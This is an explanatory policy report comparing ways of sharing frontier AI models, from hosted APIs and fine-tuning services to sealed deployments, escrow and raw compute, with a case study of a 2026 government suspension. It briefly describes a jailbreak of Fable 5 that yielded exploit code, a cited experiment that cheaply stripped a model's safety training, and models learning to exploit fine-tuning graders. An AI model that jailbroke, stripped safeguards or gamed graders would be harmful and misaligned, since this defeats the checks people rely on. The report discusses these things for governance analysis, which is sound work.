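# Sharing frontier AI by means between API access and raw compute

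## What options lie between a hosted model and raw compute?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and few organisations can build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A state or firm that lacks the money, chips or engineers can still get the use of such a model from a supplier, meaning the company or state that developed it.

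The two familiar ways to share frontier AI are hosted access and raw compute. Under hosted access, the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, and the recipient (the state, firm or institution that gets access) sends it requests through an application or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. With raw compute, the recipient gets AI chips, or rented time on them, and trains or runs whatever model it likes. Other arrangements fall between these two, giving the recipient more than the ability to send requests but less than full freedom over what to train or run. They matter most between countries, including under any future agreement that caps the training of frontier models and requires that the other parties get something in return.

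### What the weights are, and why a copy is final

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights and so its behaviour or skills.

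Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The examples in the model's technical documentation run it on eight, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If speed scales with the number of chips, eight of the kind Mistral trained on would have needed more than eighty years to do the same training. So a recipient with modest hardware gains much more from a copy of the weights than from a few extra GPUs.

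That copy is also small. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. Developers can make the file smaller by using fewer bytes per parameter, but this makes each number less precise. Using more bytes makes the file larger. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or a little over half a byte per parameter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes about two and a quarter hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

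Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Hugging Face can take down a download page, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep running it or upload it elsewhere. A supplier that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas one that has published the weights can only release a new version and hope people switch. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a supplier also cannot monitor how a downloaded copy is used, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, retire the model or update the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Safeguards trained into the weights are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for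 under $200 of computing.

A supplier could give the weights only to people it trusts, but this has a poor record. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers, case by case, and one week after it began taking requests the weights were online for anyone (Brammer 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked twelve days into the hosted period (Solaiman 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Neither case is much evidence about a single ministry with a guarded data centre, though one leaked copy would be enough for the supplier to lose control of the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the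 best-resourced attackers.

Open weights, which anyone may download, are the natural comparison point because releasing them ends the supplier's technical control. Mistral put Large 4 online as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and gave developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities about three weeks to test it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company used this time for extra training, which raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Mistral could still have decided not to release the weights during those weeks. Since it published them on 29 October, it has had to rely on a licence that requires anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to buy separate commercial terms, and it can enforce that requirement only by legal means.

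Open weights alone do not solve the recipient's problem either. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) separates availability from accessibility: a model may be free to download and still be useless to people without the hardware, interfaces or skills to run it. Its example is Meta's Llama 3 405B, which many people who want to work with it cannot afford to run. A recipient of raw compute does not have to start from scratch, because it can load open weights onto the chips the same day, but this does not give it a frontier model whose developer has kept the weights private.

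### Five arrangements in between

A fine-tuning service, which companies already sell, is the option closest to hosted access. The recipient uploads its own data, the supplier trains a private version of the model on it, and the recipient uses that version through the API. The supplier keeps both the original weights and the altered ones.

In a sealed on-premise deployment, the model runs on hardware at the recipient's site, and the recipient can use it but cannot read its weights. This relies on encryption and on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement proving which software it is running. Because the model runs on site, the recipient's data can stay there too.

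A model tied to continuing permission works only while somebody keeps renewing that permission, for instance by issuing a key that expires. Ordinary software has long used time-limited licence keys. For AI models, the stronger versions, in which the model itself performs badly without a secret key, are small research prototypes.

With escrow, the supplier gives the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, to a third party that releases them only on agreed conditions. For example, the third party might release them if the supplier cuts off a service it had promised to maintain. Until then, the recipient has only a promise of the model. Escrow of frontier weights is still a proposal.

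Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The supplier keeps the large model and gives the recipient the small one, including its weights. Any protection against proliferation (the spread of a dangerous capability to actors the supplier did not choose) has to come from what the small model cannot do.

Parties can combine these options. For example, a sealed machine may also need a new key every month, and an escrow deposit can back an ordinary hosted service.

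### Structured access and the scales of openness

The search for a middle option began with worries about publication. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible misuse. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this approach was too blunt, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI could not control any of the versions once they were downloaded. Both criticisms also apply to distilled models.

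His own proposal starts from the observation that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work on the right computer. A developer cannot usefully share half of the information. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete working model. A developer who shares information also cannot take it back or stop the receiver from passing it on. The owner of a tool can lend it and limit what it is used for, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

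Structured access means controlling how users interact with a model, both to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the model. Shevlane calls the first kind of measure use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and the second kind modification and reproduction controls. The distinction is useful here because a recipient that accepts limits on use may still insist on being able to modify the model.

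Suppliers cannot fully prevent users from reproducing a model, even when it runs on the supplier's own servers, because a user can collect the model's answers and train a similar model on them. Limits on the number of requests slow this down. Shevlane still considered the cloud much better suited to structured access than a user's own hardware, where he called the effort an "uphill struggle". He accepted that some cases require local hardware, such as a self-driving car that cannot count on a connection. A government that fears being disconnected for political reasons is in a similar position.

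The approach appeals to suppliers because they can change their minds about access. People often learn what a technology does only when it is too late to reverse it, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane argues that developers are less exposed to this problem if they can later withdraw or narrow access. An obvious objection is that this gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that handing out copies gives each user the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. If people want a say, he suggests, regulators or an independent repository of hosted models could make the decisions about access. This only partly answers the concerns of a recipient state, which may care more about being free to use the technology than about having a say in how others use it. It would also have no more control over a regulator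 in the supplier's country than over the company.

Solaiman's 2023 scale of access, one of several, has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. She treats gating, or vetting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to any form of hosting or download. Gating works reasonably well with hosting, where the developer can close an account. She calls it unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with each other.

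Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed people in the field to find out what outside safety researchers need. Their paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divides access into separate permissions instead of a ladder. A researcher might be allowed to sample from a model (send prompts and read the replies), fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify those internals, or get background information such as the training data. Separate permissions suit negotiated access better than a ladder does, since a supplier can grant some and refuse others. For example, a supplier might well let a recipient fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

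Brammer's scale, drawn up for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has seven levels: fully closed, publication of a paper, two grades of API access, two grades of download, and fully open. Brammer rated each level against six kinds of risk, relying on a working group's judgement where data were lacking. A fine-tuning service has no level of its own, and the richer of the two API grades includes controls meant to prevent fine-tuning. Unlike Shevlane, Brammer uses "structured access" to mean gradually opening one component after another.

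The most official scale of sharing options is a seven-row table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One row now covers fine-tuning through an API, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example, and the next covers models whose weights anyone can download. The table has no entry for sealed systems, permission-tied models or escrowed weights, which all belong between those two rows.

The gap makes sense because all of these scales except Bucknall and Trager's list rank how open a model is to the public, and a sealed machine in one country's data centre is barely open to the public. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) noted in *Position Paper* that research on access had concentrated on the public and neglected governments, among others. They split an access decision into the part of the model on offer, the style of access, and the group that gets it. They also warn that the word "spectrum"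 suggests that usefulness rises with openness, which need not be so.

Later researchers have considered more specific recipients, but have not quite addressed states that want to use a model. Toh and Jain separate how a developer releases a model from who may have a given capability, and propose that regulators sort systems into three tiers. For the top tier, they still rely on hosted interfaces or structured-access agreements with vetted organisations. RUSI (2026), the London defence think tank, studied secure access to closed models for evaluation companies and independent researchers, but did not cover government regulators.

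### Five questions for a named recipient

When the recipient is one named state or firm, five questions distinguish the options better than the model's openness to everyone else does.

1. Who holds the weights? An encrypted file counts for little if the holder has no key.
2. Who controls the hardware? Whoever has the machine can open it, unplug it or take it off the network.
3. What can the recipient change? The answer may be the prompts only, the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, or anything at all.
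4. What can the supplier see? The logs in which a supplier might spot misuse may also contain the recipient's secrets.
5. What can the supplier withdraw, and how fast? Ending a recipient's ability to use a model after granting it is called revocation, and a cut-off that takes a year is a very different thing from one that takes a minute.

For the familiar arrangements the answers are fairly plain.

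| | Hosted access | Open weights | Raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The supplier | Everyone with a copy | The recipient, for any model it trains or downloads |
| Who controls the hardware? | The supplier or its cloud provider | Whoever runs the copy | The recipient if it owns the chips, the provider if it rents them |
| What can the recipient change? | Its prompts and the software around the model | Everything, trained-in safeguards included | Everything |
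| What can the supplier see? | Requests and answers, if it keeps logs | Almost nothing after the download | Little on chips the recipient owns; at least the amount of use on rented ones |
| What can the supplier withdraw, and how fast? | The whole service, at once | Nothing that anyone has already downloaded | Rented time, at once; not chips already sold or weights already copied out |

Nearly every answer favours the supplier under hosted access and the recipient under open weights. The intermediate options give a mix. A fine-tuning service differs from hosted access in only one of the five answers, what the recipient can alter. A sealed system moves the hardware to the recipient's site while trying to keep the weights out of the recipient's reach. A permission scheme tries to let the supplier withdraw access even after the model has left its premises. Under escrow, who holds the weights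 depends on what has happened so far. A distilled model gets the same answers as open weights, but the model is weaker and goes to a single recipient, at least until that recipient passes it on.

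## Why might neither hosted access nor raw compute satisfy both sides?

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer that day and restored access on 1 July. Suppliers like hosted access because they can cut it off, which is also why a foreign recipient may not want to depend on it.

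### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for general use, had strong protections against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then jailbroke Fable 5, getting around its safeguards by prompting it in an unusual way. They got it to point out a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House about this (InfoQ, 2026).

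The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It was an export-control directive, which restricts what foreigners may obtain, and it covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, though its older models stayed available. The National Law Review described the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

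Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given no details of their concern in the letter and only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company said the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

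Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the one working exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order removed very little hacking capability from the world, because anyone who wanted it could get it elsewhere.

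Access came back in stages. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, on 26 June. The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees but not foreign institutions. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

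A customer in Brazil or Germany got no notice and had no say in the terms. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had gone into ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

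The practical damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and they could go back to an older Claude model. The National Law Review warned that services might be interrupted at some companies that had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically. The same order would be much more serious against a model that a health service had used for two years.

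### Who gets the strongest model at all

A supplier can also withhold a model from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It gave access to eleven named partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over forty other organisations that maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a large cloud provider, without receiving the weights.

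Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Semafor reported that the US government was concerned that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. By October Anthropic had turned the scheme into a programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

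Giving defenders access first is a sensible way to handle a model like Mythos, and only hosting lets the supplier change who has access later. This arrangement suits a country less well if its banks and power companies are not included. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Fable 5, released in June, could not substitute for Mythos because its safeguards were built to refuse much of the security work that Mythos was for. So a state can have hosted access to a supplier's ordinary products and still lack the model it most wants.

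### Leicht's three risks for an importer

*Import Imperatives*, an essay Anton Leicht published before the directive, describes what can go wrong for a country that buys its AI from abroad. Leicht writes for "middle powers", countries outside the United States and China that he believes cannot build frontier models because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent. He thinks they should import AI instead, despite the risks. He also co-wrote a report on how the United States might promote AI exports to its allies, so he is hardly neutral on whether importing is a good idea.

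The mildest risk is that a supplier may raise its prices each year or keep the full-strength model for others, much as ordinary software vendors take advantage of customers who cannot leave. Leicht's remedy is to keep suppliers competing. He argues that a country should avoid data-centre deals that tie it to one developer, and should own its scaffolding (the software that connects a model to the systems around it) so that it can swap one model for another.

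Throttled supply is harder to deal with. Letting a customer keep using an ordinary program costs the vendor little, but an AI model needs chips every time it answers. The supplier may prefer to use those chips for a large training run or for customers in its own country, or may hold back supply to keep prices up, as the oil cartel OPEC does. Importers cannot stockpile AI as they can oil. Suppliers can also blame a cutback on a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht suggests that importers buy inference from providers in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and their own countries. Building enough domestic computing power to run the models would protect importers better but cost more.

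The worst case is a complete cut-off, for which he uses Russia as a comparison. He considers it unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. An importer could protect itself fully only by running its whole economy on its own models and chips, which he thinks would bankrupt it in peacetime. He proposes two partial protections. The first is secure domestic data centres for work that national security depends on, with contracts that let developers' models run there. The second is a somewhat weaker fallback model from a developer in an allied country, such as Mistral.

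The June directive only partly fits this scheme. Leicht pictures a cut-off as an extreme act against another country, but this one was a temporary safety measure that also hit Americans. That makes cut-offs more likely than he suggests, because a government that means no harm to its allies may still order one. But it also makes them easier to survive. The ability to swap models, which he offers as a cheap remedy against high prices, was good protection against a nineteen-day suspension of two models.

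Switching between American suppliers would have helped an importer less if the controls had spread, because the suppliers are under the same government. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining about "the government picking the customers".

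### What hosting gives both sides

Leicht says API access and consumer subscriptions alone are "obviously not a serious sovereign channel" for something a country depends on strategically. The buyer can rarely enforce the terms, has little say over how the supplier handles confidential data, and has no guarantee that it can move its work to another developer. The developers are also young companies that keep changing their prices and products.

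All of that is true of an ordinary commercial account. But hosting also has benefits that a recipient would lose by leaving it.

One reason is monitoring. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for thirty days to study jailbreaks, and it watches for attacks so it can shut them down quickly. This protects the supplier from having its model used in a crime, and it protects everyone else, including recipient countries, from the criminals. But a foreign ministry using the model would leave a month of its prompts with an American company.

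With hosted access, the supplier can also update the safeguards centrally. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Users did not have to install anything. But the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to an older model. Foreign customers therefore returned to a slightly different product, redesigned in talks between Anthropic and the US government.

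The recipient also gets the newest model that the supplier is willing to offer, without buying or running any hardware. For most users this is the main attraction. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists avoiding the cost of research and development as an advantage of sharing access. It also describes limits. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. When the report was written, having Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a million tokens (words or parts of words) and write another million cost about $18, or roughly 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries could help, though buyers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. In January 2025, OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT at any price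 in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Venezuela.

For a company or a university, these benefits will usually outweigh the risk of losing a model for a few weeks. Leicht's claim is strongest for services a state cannot do without, but even there he objects mostly to the contract. He wants a framework agreement, backed by governments, that would supply some capabilities directly to the state and set guarantees for private buyers. Firms and consumers would still mostly use APIs and subscriptions.

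A better contract would help with prices and data, but it would not have prevented the June suspension, because Anthropic was obeying its own government. A promise of continued access would hold in such a case only if it also bound that government. The closest existing example Leicht can name is a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which he says had already stalled.

### What raw compute gives, and what it leaves out

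Sharing computing power addresses many of these complaints. Dennis and colleagues call it flexible because the recipient can use it to train a new model, fine-tune an existing one or run applications, without foreign approval for each use. They connect this with technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Most leading models work best in English, but a country with its own computing power could build models for its own languages, for local farming and health problems, or for places with unreliable internet.

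But training takes data, skilled people and knowledge of methods as well as chips, and Dennis and colleagues stress that a large amount of one input may be worth little without the others. Some of the largest known training datasets hold more than 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 128 million books. Top researchers can earn over a million dollars a year, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model, cost an estimated $191 million, and the report cites a forecast of up to $1 billion for one training run by 2027.

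Leicht adds that the frontier keeps moving. The most ambitious projects in middle powers promise to match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. He is especially worried about a government that spends a few hundred million on a national model and then makes its ministries and firms use it. Such a project fails slowly, and the officials who paid for it have strong reason to wait another year before admitting the failure.

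Suppliers worry instead that the recipient will succeed. A state that trains its own model decides which safeguards to include, and it may include none. Dennis and colleagues warn that more people could get hold of a system that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that having more developers near the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests in order to release first. They cite formal models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes this worse by bringing a state that was too far behind to compete close enough to try. Large amounts of raw compute would be an especially risky reward for accepting an agreement that caps training, because they would also give the country the means to break the cap.

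Supplier states also have commercial and military reasons to hold back. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, and leading AI companies want all the chips they can get. Dennis and colleagues conclude that states that value their chips highly will often have little interest in buying or subsidising them for other governments. They see more promise in a shared pool, modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN, which European states run jointly, or in subsidies for particular developers.

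### Owned chips and rented time

How much independence raw compute gives a recipient depends on who owns the chips. A donor can hand over physical chips, which the recipient keeps in its own building, or pay for time on a cloud provider's chips, which the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw as needed. Dennis and colleagues list this as an advantage of cloud computing, since a poor country avoids a large investment in hardware and the donor can adapt the support to each project. But a recipient that leaves a hosted model for fear of being cut off, and rents chips in the same foreign country, faces the same risk and now also has to build or find its own model.

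It can reduce that risk by copying its trained weights out of the cloud, as long as it has somewhere else to run them. But it can keep working when relations break down only if it owns its chips. The supplier can then only withhold replacements, spare parts and newer chips, which takes years to have much effect.

A cloud provider can classify its customers' workloads to check whether anyone is training a dangerous model, and stop the job if so. If the chips are in another country's data centre, the supplier would need inspectors or controls built into the chips. Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research, and that monitoring would in any case reduce the self-determination that the chips were meant to provide.

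Leicht advises countries to run models at home, but having its own chips is not enough to protect a country from throttling. The country must either find a developer that agrees to let its model run outside the developer's own servers or accept a weaker model.

### The supplier's power to withdraw is the recipient's risk

A supplier wants to be able to end access because it cannot foresee every use of a model or every change of government in the recipient country. But that power puts the recipient at risk of being cut off. The faster the supplier can act, and the fewer people whose consent it needs, the less sense it makes for the recipient to run hospitals or tax offices on the model.

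The power to revoke access matters even when nobody uses it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a helpful arrangement could become coercive if a country comes to rely on foreign AI for its growth and public services, and the supplier's government then threatens to revoke access unless the country adopts certain policies. They also warn that a country that plans around a promised benefit and then loses it may end up more vulnerable than if the promise had never been made.

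The supplier's ability to withdraw makes bargaining difficult. A state might agree to limit its own AI development in return for a share of the benefits, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this exchange is attractive only if the promise to share is credible. The more easily the supplier can withdraw, the less the promise is worth to a state that has limited its own development. But a supplier that can't withdraw may be unwilling to share at all.

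The two sides disagree about only some uses of the supplier's power over the model. A recipient loses little when the supplier fixes a jailbreak or closes a hacker's account, but it loses a great deal when a foreign government shuts down the whole model over a dispute that doesn't involve the recipient. The supplier can do all of these things under hosted access, but almost none of them if the recipient owns the chips. The intermediate options are meant to let the supplier keep some of these powers while giving up others.

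## How much can a recipient change through a fine-tuning service?

A fine-tuning service requires less of the supplier than any other arrangement between hosted access and raw compute, because no weights leave the supplier's servers. A health ministry might use one to get a model that sorts patients' letters into the ministry's own categories or drafts replies in its house style. For many jobs, describing the categories or style in every prompt is enough. Fine-tuning is for cases where instructions alone don't reliably produce the right behaviour, or where the prompts would become too long and expensive.

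### How a tuning job runs

The recipient first prepares a file of examples. Google advises customers to supply at least 100 to 500. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to its most elaborate method, suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred and sets a limit of 50,000.

After the customer uploads a training file, the supplier's software screens it for harmful content. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said in 2025 that a job fails if the data contain harmful material, such as hateful or violent content, above a set severity. Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

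The supplier then trains the model on its own machines. The customer can watch the scores during training, and OpenAI's customers can also pause the job to try out a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version. When training ends, the supplier tests the model for harmful behaviour. If it passes, the customer gets a name or address to use in its API requests, but never receives the weights.

In return for fine-tuning access, the recipient gives the provider a collection of its best examples in one file, often with its own standards for a good answer. An ordinary API customer reveals its prompts one at a time. OpenAI charges customers less to use the tuned model if they agree to share their fine-tuning data with the company.

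Tuning may also be available in fewer places than the model itself. In November 2026 Google began processing requests to its Gemini 3.8 Flash model inside Japan and Canada for customers who need their data to stay there. But tuning jobs for that model run only in the United States or the European Union, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A Japanese ministry could therefore keep its everyday requests in Japan, but would have to send its training examples abroad to tune the model.

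### Learning from examples, preferences or grades

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the recipient wants. Training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, output in a fixed format, and models that keep failing to follow instructions.

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This can help when people find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write a perfect one. The usual technique is direct preference optimization (DPO). According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, it suits subjective judgements, such as whether a summary stresses the right things or a chat message has the right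 tone.

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grading rule instead of example answers. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program called a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

OpenAI's guide gives an example in which a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model must reply "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. Half the score depends on whether the verdict matches the reference answer, and the other half comes from a second AI model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1. A correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.5 would score 0.75.

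This method lets a recipient train a model for skills the recipient can check but can't easily demonstrate thousands of times. OpenAI suggests using it for medical diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law. But a model that never succeeds at a task can't learn it this way, because there are no good answers to reinforce. If qualified experts disagree about the right answer, the grades will be too inconsistent for the model to learn much. The model may also learn to exploit the grader, earning high scores with wrong answers, so OpenAI advises customers to inspect the results themselves.

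In all of these services, the supplier decides how training works, and the recipient chooses the data, the grader and a few settings. With Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, the customer instead writes its own training program and sends commands for individual steps, such as "compute how the weights should change on this batch", "apply the change" and "produce a sample", while the company runs the chips. This lets researchers try training methods that the other services don't offer. At launch, however, Tinker worked with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A supplier that offered the same access to a private frontier model would give recipients much finer control over training, and would have to screen programs as well as files.

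### Low-rank adapters

If a supplier altered all of a large model's weights for each customer, it would have to store and load a full copy for every one of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, avoids this. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W untouched and trains a small correction to it:

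W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million parameters. B might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. But B and A contain only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters in total, 0.39% as many as W. At two bytes per parameter, W takes up about 134 megabytes, and the correction, stored as B and A, takes up about half a megabyte. The trained corrections for all the chosen matrices make up the adapter.

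The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A condenses W's 8,192 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into a correction to W's output. The correction can only combine 16 basic patterns of change, however long the training lasts. A rank of 64 would allow 64 patterns and need four times as many parameters.

Google gives its customers some control over how much fine-tuning can change a model by letting them choose an "adapter size". Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that a larger size lets the model learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

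Adapters appeal to suppliers because one copy of the base model (the original model that the adapters modify) can serve many customers. The supplier adds each customer's small adapter when that customer's requests arrive, and removing it leaves the original model unchanged.

### Who keeps the adapter

A contract can give a customer sole use of its tuned model, or even call the model the customer's property, without giving the customer a copy. OpenAI's and Google's routine fine-tuning services let the customer use the tuned model through the supplier's API for as long as the supplier allows.

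A supplier could hand over the adapter without the base model, since the file would contain B and A but not W. Tinker let its customers download what they had trained. They could also download the open base model, so they could run the two together on other hardware.

With a private model, the exported adapter would do nothing by itself, because it is a set of corrections to weights the recipient doesn't have. Adding it to a different model wouldn't work either, because that model has different weights and often matrices of another size. A recipient might still want a copy in case it later obtains the base model, for example through escrow. Otherwise, the most useful things it has are its training examples, its grader and its tests for judging a replacement, all of which it can take to another supplier.

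### What tuning achieves, and where more text is needed

Suppliers' own success stories are the easiest evidence to find and the least reliable. Microsoft reports a 30% improvement for DraftWise, a legal technology company that used reinforcement fine-tuning on its own legal data to help lawyers draft and review contracts. Microsoft sells the service, so this example is better evidence of what customers use it for than of the improvement another customer should expect.

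In general, tuning changes how a model behaves more readily than what it knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on trillions of tokens of text. If the ministry's model already knows medicine, a few hundred examples may teach it the ministry's categories, but they won't teach it a branch of medicine that was missing from its pretraining data.

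To add a large body of knowledge, developers use continued pretraining, which trains the model on more ordinary text instead of on prompts and answers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) tested low-rank adapters on both kinds of training, using Llama 2 models and data on programming and mathematics. One set of experiments used about 100,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, and the other used up to 20 billion tokens of text. With adapters of the usual small size, the models learned substantially less than when training altered all of the weights. Full training produced changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapters allow. However, the models trained with adapters kept more of their existing ability in other subjects.

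The continued pretraining in Biderman's experiment also used far more data than OpenAI allows in a reinforcement fine-tuning job. A job can include up to 50,000 examples, which would total 50 million tokens if each were 1,000 tokens long. The experiment used about 20 billion tokens, 400 times as many.

Supervised tuning may not be enough for a country that wants a model for a language the supplier has largely neglected. It can make the model answer in that language more consistently and use the right official terms, but a model trained on little text in the language will probably remain weak at understanding it. The country would then need continued pretraining on a large collection of texts. A supplier can offer this without giving the recipient the weights. Amazon's Nova Forge, announced in December 2025, lets customers start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, train them on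 a mix of their own data and Amazon's, and use the result on Amazon's cloud.

When the model lacks specific facts, such as this year's benefit rates, the recipient can often put the relevant documents into the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The recipient can then update a document without retraining the model.

### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's list of tunable models contained only models older than GPT-5, the example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI was also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

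Microsoft has kept more of OpenAI's models open to tuning. In May 2026 it listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as generally available but "gated", which normally means customers need approval. It had also extended tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for organisations that became customers by 31 March.

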